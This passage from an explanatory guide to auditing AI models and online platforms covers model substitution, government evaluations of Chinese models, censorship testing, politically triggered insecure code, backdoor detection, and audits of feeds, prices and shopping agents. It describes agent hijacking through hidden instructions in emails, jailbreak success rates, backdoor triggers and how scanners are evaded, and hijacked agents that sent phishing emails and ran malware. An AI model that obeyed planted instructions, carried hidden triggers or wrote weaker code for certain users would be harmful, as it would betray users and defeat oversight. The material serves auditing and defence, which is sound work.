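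The method missed two Qwen 3.8 models and two DeepSeek V4 models. Models in one family can have different tokenizers or templates for wrapping messages, so the score measured something narrower than family. Testing more pairs like the first 12 would not have revealed this. An auditor should test a threshold on models that differ from those used to set it.

Four of the six pairs without a verdict were unrelated. If Chen had treated missing counts as a mismatch, the method would have scored four correct answers without comparing anything.

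### Closed models and hardware attestation

An auditor can use the developer's own service as a reference for checking a reseller, but not for checking the developer. Comparing later answers with saved, dated samples may reveal a change, but not whether the original label was right. Parikh ran into this problem with Mistral's own service, where the model labelled Mistral Small 3.2 answered most like a later Mistral release in two of three runs. Parikh left the case unresolved because the two releases share a tokenizer, so billed token counts could not distinguish them, and because a fixed hidden prefix might have changed the answers.

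A company may also sell a model under its own brand without naming the model it is based on. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model. Bruckner found that the model's answers matched those of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as closely as two samples from one model typically match. Parikh's questions produced the same match. This is good evidence that the two models behave alike, but it doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen3 235B. An operator can also imitate another model's fingerprint, so a close match doesn't prove that two models are the same.

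Hardware attestation would replace the comparison of answers with a signed record of what is running. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software and weights and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published model. The record must also be tied to the auditor's connection, or the host could attest one machine and answer from another. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply the correct hash, which it could do without revealing the weights.

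Another approach is for the host to send a mathematical proof with each answer. Generating these proofs has been far too slow for large models: Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Attestation is more practical, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the host has to agree to take part, which a reseller that substitutes models can refuse to do.

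## Testing a foreign model for censorship, security faults and hidden triggers

An auditor testing DeepSeek first has to choose between several systems with that name. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and runs an app and an API, a service that other companies' software can query. Third parties also host their own copies. The app may have filters that the weights lack, and a host may have compressed its copy or added instructions.

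The data risks also differ between versions. The app sends whatever a user types to DeepSeek, and a hosted copy sends it to the host. A company that runs the weights on its own servers can keep its data private, but it is exposed to any faults in the model without the developer's filters. The auditor should test the version that the people at risk use.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It warned that tests of Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on security. CAISI used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in its set-up. Any auditor who runs a downloaded model should do the same, because configuration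 mistakes can make the model perform worse.

### What the government evaluations measured

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its reports cover different faults, so if a report doesn't mention a fault in a model, that may only mean that CAISI didn't test for it.

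| Published | Model | Measured | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, state narratives, adoption | DeepSeek's own app and API |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | Hijacking, jailbreaks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | Censorship, hijacking, jailbreaks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Censorship, Z.ai's own API |
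| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Cyber capability | Censorship, hijacking, non-cyber skills |

NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

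One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or website that an agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading US models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

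CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US models. NIST's summary gives this result and the hijacking result only as ratios. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to use the model.

**Kimi K2 Thinking** comes from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. CAISI asked it political questions in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the DeepSeek results.

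CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. It estimated ability from results on nine benchmarks, assuming that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. By this estimate, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old.

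CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly available attacks against GLM-5.2, and none hijacked it. CAISI also used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than closed US models. The results for DeepSeek are therefore weak evidence about Chinese models in general. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

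CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their capabilities, then switched them on to measure what the public could get the models to do. It added none to GLM-5.2, because a company running the weights itself would not have them by default. The comparison is useful to such a company, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the models' training.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests, because the model's hosting set-up limited what the two institutes could run. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. In another test of 41 tasks, it never built an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the most capable US models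 did so in 20 tasks on average.

Even scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on that exploit test in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 report.

### How to measure censorship

A refusal to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 may be censorship, but a cautious model might refuse to discuss any massacre. The auditor needs a matched question, perhaps about the killings in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980. The test then has four steps:

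1. Write pairs of questions that differ in political sensitivity but are similar in violence, tone and obscurity.
2. Ask both questions in each language, in separate conversations.
3. Score each reply separately for refusal, evasion, factual error and official framing.
4. For each language and each kind of failure, subtract the rate on the matched questions from the rate on the sensitive ones.

Running the same test on the weights and the hosted service helps locate the cause of a refusal. If only the hosted service refuses, the operator has probably added a filter or an instruction. If both refuse, the behaviour is probably in the weights.

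*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested 46 models from 28 developers on 32 questions sensitive to the CCP and 32 matched questions. The extra refusals on the sensitive questions came mainly from Chinese models. People also reviewed 128 answers in Chinese from four models. Alibaba's Qwen answered every question, so counting refusals would have given it a perfect score, but 94% of its answers used official propaganda framing. Of DeepSeek's answers, 78% used that framing and 34% contained factual errors.

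Testing only in English would have missed much of this. Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused to answer or gave slanted answers in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese.

Varying the wording of questions can help distinguish censorship from general caution. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as questions became more provocative, but Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square.

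*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave four Chinese models requests about collective action that differed only in whether the subject was China, a foreign country or an invented name. Replies that neither complied nor openly refused made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. In another test, the models only had to label how likely an activity was to lead to collective action. ByteDance's Doubao refused 84.7% of the time when the activity was political, set in China and likely to mobilise people, but never refused on the 24 matched apolitical items.

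CAISI's score for Kimi K2 Thinking is narrower because, by CAISI's description, it counts only agreement with talking points. A model that refused every question could therefore look uncensored.

The same tests can find refusals in US and European models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked Western, Russian and Chinese models about political figures. Google's Gemini app had a higher overall refusal rate than most because of its safety filters. Qwen, France's Mistral and Russia's YandexGPT were the most likely to write a refusal rather than return an error or a stock message. Some of those refusals came from models that did not recognise the person, so they were not necessarily censorship. However, models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere.

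The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. According to the article, DeepSeek's censorship also persists when people run the weights privately.

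For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike ran the weights of DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter and asked for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the time. In some cases its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal.

Editing a model's weights may remove censorship. Hirundo, an Israeli startup, tested Qwen on 500 prompts and reported censorship, propaganda or bias in 89.8% of its answers to the sensitive ones, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. After Hirundo edited the weights, the rate fell to 2.8%. Both figures come from Hirundo's test of its own technique, and they don't separate censorship from propaganda and bias. Hirundo also calls the edited model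 "Westernized", which is a different aim from neutrality.

### Political words and insecure code

In its main experiment, CrowdStrike tested whether political words affect work unrelated to politics. It gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and varied a sentence saying who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of that sentence, making 30,250 requests in total. Another language model judged how secure the code was.

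With no words added to the prompt, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although it works out to 43%.

Each version of the sentence produced 250 replies. If both rates come from 250 replies, the gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only Tibetan control systems, but with 120 versions to compare with the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. This calculation is approximate because the same 50 tasks recur throughout.

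Lawfare suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking its most striking result, because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan settings. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which are harder to attribute to chance. Publishing all 121 rates would largely settle whether the result was cherry-picked.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in others. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association may have affected its code. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

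The automated judge could also have caused part of the gap. It was 91% accurate on 85 replies that a person had scored, but CrowdStrike does not report its accuracy separately for replies to prompts with political words, so the judge may have scored those more harshly.

Insecure code is also common when the prompt contains no political words. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company OX Security asked the AI coding tools Lovable, Base44 and Bolt to build a simple wiki app. All three produced the same kind of serious flaw, even when the request included the word "secure". An auditor therefore has to show that a particular word makes the code worse.

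The closest thing to a replication is *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen. It covered newer models and mainly tested a different trigger, whether the code was for the US government. The figures are changes in a vulnerability score for an administration tool the models built.

| Model | Change when coding for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
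| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% |

Only Qwen's change is large, and Booz Allen published no margins of error with these figures. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below the American model's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. A model's country of origin was therefore a poor predictor of its code's security.

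Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. If a model refused different tasks for different customers, the remaining runs would not be comparable.

As a control, Booz Allen also wrote coding requests from US agencies, such as detecting a country's hackers, in two versions, one about China and one about Russia. It says that every Chinese model always refused the China version and always accepted the Russia version. This is hard to reconcile with its own chart, where no model's average refusal rate on China-related tasks exceeds 80%.

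Booz Allen found no backdoors and had no proof that any flaw was intentional, but it still recommended banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure. It also promotes its own model-testing tools in the report, so it has a commercial interest in the issue.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a trigger. CrowdStrike could guess which words to try, but a backdoor's trigger may be a phrase that nobody would guess.

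If a trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent prompts, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A deliberately chosen phrase can be far rarer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, so random testing would almost certainly miss a particular one.

Even a prompt that contains the trigger may not reveal the problem. If a word raises the rate of insecure code from 19% to 27.2%, most replies will still be secure. An auditor who already suspected the word would need about 414 replies to prompts with it and 414 to prompts without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the sample-size formula used for the bank's chat assistant.

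With open weights, the auditor can search the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that works in three stages:

1. It tries to make the model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised in training.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those examples.
3. It ranks the strings by how much they disturb the model's outputs and its attention, the internal process that determines which parts of the input influence each word.

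The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner was less reliable when the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as who the user appears to be.

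Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger phrase by analysing the weights without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models but failed on all 16 that were designed to evade it. A clean scan is therefore much better evidence against accidental or careless poisoning than against a backdoor planted by a capable state.

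Another approach is to monitor the model's activations while it runs. In experiments on models with known backdoors, simple classifiers used the activations to detect when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They worked even when their training examples did not include the trigger. A company could use such a classifier as an alarm on a model it hosts itself, but the alarm would go off only after somebody used the trigger.

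### Objections to evaluating a rival

When NIST released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opened its report on Chinese models by comparing them with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Chinese commentators object to this framing. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) introduces a translated US think-tank report by saying that such security threats ultimately serve as arguments for suppressing China.

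The politics affect what CAISI tests. It scores models for CCP narratives, so its results can't show whether US models favour Washington's. But a political motive doesn't make a measurement wrong, and some of CAISI's findings favour Chinese developers. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Its estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind is also close to others. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, and other estimates were around seven, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

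A more specific objection concerns the choice of comparison models. MeriTalk noted that xAI's Grok was missing from the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. Adding a less secure US model would have narrowed the gap, so "12 times more likely than US models" applies only to the US models CAISI chose. The finding that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best relied on GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). For V4 Pro, CAISI explained that it excluded US models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

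Critics also can't check tests that CAISI keeps private, including its hijacking test and PortBench, a software engineering test. CAISI has a good reason to keep them private, because developers can train on public tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, close to Opus 4.6's 91%, but it scored 44% on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Training on public tests could explain that pattern, but so could a weakness in long programming tasks.

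CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It could let outsiders verify this by publishing a hash of the test plan in advance. An independent body could also hold the private tests and run them on models from both countries.

Speed is another problem. The Center for a New American Security report proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model and covered only a few cyber tests. A thorough censorship test in several languages, with human reviewers, would be hard to finish in three days.

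Developers' own disclosures are a poor substitute for outside testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. It gave no comparable figure for US companies, so the finding does not show that US developers disclose more.

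## Measuring what a platform's feeds, prices and assistants do

An auditor can ask a downloaded model the same question a thousand times, but nobody can download TikTok's feed, and what it shows depends on who is watching and what they watched before. A grocery app may also show two people different prices for the same eggs. The auditor therefore has to compare what different users get, either by creating fake users, recruiting volunteers or paying real users to change their settings. If the shopper is an AI agent, the auditor can also build a shop to test it in.

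### Sock puppets on TikTok

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used sock puppets, which are accounts that imitate users, to test whether TikTok's "For You" page treated Democrats and Republicans alike. The method suits TikTok because the feed, rather than the user, selects almost every video.

Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on factory-reset phones. Nine posed as Democrats and nine as Republicans, divided equally between New York, Texas and Georgia. Three more in Georgia had no politics. Every phone reported a false location and connected through a server in its supposed state. Each run took a week:

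1. On the first day, a partisan account watched up to 400 videos that favoured its party. The neutral accounts skipped this step.
2. For the next six days, the account watched whatever TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid TikTok's bot detection.
3. Three language models read the transcripts of the recommended videos and voted on whether each was political and which party it supported or attacked.
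4. The researchers paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week. If one had watched fewer videos, they cut the other's record to the same length.

The researchers attempted 567 runs over 27 weeks and kept 323, in which the accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos. Their paper, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks. They saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

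To test whether Republican videos were recommended more often because they were more popular, the researchers drew random samples that favored popular videos, using 48 different formulas based on likes, shares, followers and similar measures. In the real recommendations, the Republican share of political videos exceeded the Democratic share by about 20 percentage points. None of the 48 formulas produced a gap that large, and most produced a Democratic lead.

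The study supports the claim that public measures of engagement can't explain the skew. Co-author Yasir Zaki went further, PsyPost reported, saying that differences in how people engage with the content can't explain it. But TikTok may rank videos by something outsiders can't see, such as how soon viewers swipe away. The researchers estimate that, to explain the skew, a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, plays and shares do together. They think that unlikely, but they have no data on TikTok's private measures.

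The training videos are another possible cause. The researchers matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders. An algorithm could have produced some of the skew by reacting to that difference, even if it ignored party.

Videos shown to the same account are related, so the number of accounts (323) is a better measure of sample size than the number of videos. Only 26% of the recommended videos had transcripts, but a sample of the others had a similar partisan mix.

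A platform can reasonably object that scripted accounts don't show what the average Democrat saw, since these accounts were at most a week old and watched passively, whereas a real Democrat may have trained the feed for years. The objection is weaker against the claim of unequal treatment, because the Democratic and Republican accounts followed the same script. In the team's survey of 1,008 TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. That fits the result, but people's impressions of their feeds may reflect their politics. The team's earlier sock-puppet audit of YouTube offers better support. It found a left-leaning skew, so the method evidently doesn't produce a Republican skew wherever researchers use it.

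The audit measured only what TikTok recommended, so it can't show whether anyone at the company intended the skew or whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

The accounts were hard to keep running. The phones in Texas lost their connection for weeks in the summer, when nobody was available to fix them, and two Republican channels used to train the accounts disappeared midway. The researchers had planned to continue past the January inauguration, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November and they had to stop. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 sock puppets around the same election, but they studied how an account's interests affect the amount of news and politics it sees.

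### Volunteers checking Instacart's prices

Using real customers avoids the objection to scripted accounts. But ordinary data donation works poorly for prices, because two people rarely buy the same groceries from the same shop at the same moment. The auditor can solve this by giving the volunteers a script to follow.

Three American non-profits, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, in September 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, selected the same store and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items. They sent in screenshots and stopped before paying. Because everyone shopped at once, ordinary price changes over the day could not explain why one shopper saw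 a different price from another. For the fifth test, volunteers sat in one conference room in Washington, so their location could not explain a difference either. The results looked the same as in the other four tests, although the analysis included only 14 people from the fifth.

The researchers could use the data from 193 of the 437 participants. The data from many of the others had missing items, the wrong size of box or the wrong store.

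Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins cost $3.99 for 8% of the shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. The same basket at that store cost between $114.34 and $123.93.

Most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups. A pricing experiment would produce such clear groups, but out-of-date web pages probably would not.

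The researchers also checked whether prices depended on personal characteristics. Age, race, gender and income made no statistically significant difference, and neither did previous use of Instacart in the tests that recorded it. These results are consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data. But the study averaged fewer than 40 people per basket (193 people across five baskets), so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference between groups. Instacart also said that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to set discounts.

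Some shoppers saw different discounts for the same final price. At one Washington store, everyone saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A test that recorded only the final price would have missed this.

The report's most quotable number, and its least reliable, is its estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends. In the report's published totals, the most expensive basket at each store cost 4.5% to 8.4% more than the cheapest, so $1,200 is roughly how much more a family would spend if it always got the highest prices instead of the lowest. If Instacart reassigned customers at random, much of the difference would average out over a year.

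Screenshots also can't show who set a price. Instacart said its retail partners control their prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge and had been testing how large that charge should be. Outsiders learned this only because both companies answered questions.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced that it was ending the programme, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that Instacart would no longer offer retailers the technology for charging different shoppers different prices for the same groceries. Volunteers could check that promise by repeating the test. A smaller version in November found similar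 price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts with only 88 people and two products.

### Experiments on X's users

To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions, an auditor needs real people and some control over what they see. Comparing users of two feeds doesn't work, because people choose their feeds. In 2023, X offered a "For you" tab, filled by its algorithm, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. People who had switched away from the default "For you" tab might already have had different politics from those who stayed.

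For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to one of the platform's two feeds, rather than letting them choose, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the cause. The researchers needed no help from X, because both feeds were ordinary settings that users could select.

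In all, 4,965 people finished the study. The table shows how many of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

| Feed before the study | Assigned to the algorithmic feed | Assigned to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 25.2% | 19.6% |
| Algorithmic | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Without an experiment, an auditor could compare only the people who kept their original feeds, 23.4% against 19.6%. That gap of 3.8 points mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of people's own choices. Within each row of the table, everyone had started on the same feed, and only chance decided which column they were in. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share by about 5.5 points. Among those who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off lowered the share by one point, which could easily be chance.

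Switching the algorithm on also made people 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (P = 0.004). Party allegiance did not change. The University of St.Gallen suggests this may be because it takes longer than a few weeks to shift.

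Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after it was switched off. If this is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can find no effect even though the algorithm has already changed people's views. A large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 switched the algorithm off and found no political effects.

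The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result. Among the 556 users who started on the chronological feed and whose follows the researchers could check, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the rest. The difference in following political activists of any kind was not significant at the 5% level. The effects in the two rows of the table are not clearly different either, since they differ by about 4.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors. For opinions of Zelensky, the difference is about two standard errors.

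Participants can also undo the randomisation. About 15% admitted that they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time. Dropping these people would have made the groups depend on people's choices again, so the researchers analysed everyone by assigned feed. This probably makes the effects look smaller than they are for people who complied.

Hundreds of participants donated data from their feeds. They installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, then uploaded the file. The data showed that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. But the extension worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer, so it recorded nothing that people saw on their phones.

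An experiment like this can test only the settings a platform offers. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by using a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people read it. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others, without removing any. The preregistered experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants.

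According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more felt about two points cooler. This shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. The researchers had replaced part of X's ranking with their own, so the result doesn't show what X's own ranking does.

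Both experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most. If X changed everyone's feed, people might write different posts, an effect that neither study could measure.

### Shopping agents in a test shop

An auditor can experiment on an AI shopping agent without recruiting anyone. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced ACES, a simulated shop for testing how agents choose products. Earlier test sites such as WebArena measured whether an agent could complete a whole task on the web. ACES isolates the choice of product and randomises page layout, product attributes and badges, so an auditor can compare how strongly an agent responds to price, ratings and reviews with how strongly it responds to position and promotions.

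The randomisation does the same job as on X. In a real shop, the product at the top of the page may be there because it is cheap and popular, so an agent that picks it could be responding to any of the three. A test with a simulated shop could run like this:

1. Give the agent a request, such as "buy a phone charger", and a page with eight suitable products.
2. Before each trial, shuffle the positions, vary the prices and ratings, and put a badge such as "sponsored" on a product chosen at random.
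3. Start a new session each time and record which product the agent buys.
4. Estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

A common model for the last step gives each product i a score, sᵢ, which is the sum of the effects of its features. The probability that the agent picks it is:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₈)]

Suppose a retailer runs the agent, and the auditor wants to know whether it favours the retailer's own brand. If the brand name adds 0.4 to a product's score, the agent is about 1.5 times (exp(0.4)) as likely to pick that product as an otherwise identical rival. If each 1% increase in price subtracts 0.08 from the score, the brand name raises the score as much as a 5% discount would. A regulator can understand the equivalent discount more easily than a coefficient.

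The auditor also has to assign the brand name at random, because a retailer's own products may be cheaper. Each charger should carry the retailer's name in some trials and a competitor's in others. Even then, a preference for the name doesn't prove loyalty, since the model may have learned from its training data that the brand is well known. The auditor should show the same pages to agents from other companies for comparison. Suppose the retailer's agent picks the retailer's brand over an identical rival in 60% of trials, ten points above an even split. If the other agents pick it in 56%, only four of those ten points are specific to the retailer's agent.

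Swapping names can miss the kind of bias that American Airlines built into its SABRE booking system, where criteria that looked neutral favoured its own flights. An agent that puts great weight on same-day delivery would likewise favour its operator if only the operator offered it. To catch this, the auditor must also vary delivery times and compare the weight the agent gives them with what customers asked for.

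A simulated shop tests only the agent's final choice among the products it is shown. A retailer could leave competitors out of the search results that its agent receives, and the agent could then choose impartially from a biased list. The retailer may also add hidden instructions to its live service, and an auditor who tests only the underlying model in their own harness would miss them. If the live agent can browse other websites, the auditor can send it to the test shop. Otherwise the auditor has to test it in the retailer's own shop, where they have far less control over the page.

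### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ in how real the users are and how much the auditor can control. The last column describes typical legal risks, which vary by country.

| Design | Realism | Control | Cost | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Real platform, invented users | High over the user's behaviour, none over the platform | Months of upkeep; 244 of 567 TikTok runs unusable | High: false accounts and evading bot detection usually break the platform's terms |
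| Volunteers with a script | Real platform, real accounts | Moderate: same items at the same time, but people make mistakes | Staff time; data from 244 of 437 Instacart shoppers unusable | Low for screenshots of one's own account; the auditor must protect personal data |
| Switching feeds | Real users and the platform's own feeds | Moderate: only existing settings, and some people don't comply | Thousands of paid participants for weeks | Low if participants consent and use ordinary settings |
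| Reranking by extension | Real users, altered feed | High over the order of posts | Special software and over 1,000 participants | Moderate: the platform may object to software that alters its pages |
| Simulated shop | Artificial shop, real model | Almost complete | Building the shop, then the price of model queries | Low: no contact with the retailer's systems, though the model provider's terms apply |

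An auditor who suspects unequal prices should probably start with volunteers, because they are quick to organise and anyone can understand their screenshots. Sock puppets are better for testing effects that build up as the platform learns about a user, since the auditor controls the account's whole history. Neither method can show that a platform changes people's opinions, which requires an experiment on people.

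Two good experiments on the same platform can seem to disagree. Piccardi and colleagues found that reordering posts on X changed people's feelings towards the opposing party. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's whole algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

One experiment moved hostile posts up or down, which isolates a single feature of the feed. The other switched users from a chronological feed to X's algorithm, which changes many features at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. The chronological feed may also contain plenty of hostile posts from accounts that people chose to follow. One study took place in a quiet summer and the other during a presidential campaign.

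The results may not conflict. If people's ratings of a party have a standard deviation of 25 points, a change of two points is 0.08 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues could have missed an effect that small, because their margins of error on several other outcomes were about 0.1 standard deviations either way for people who started on the chronological feed.

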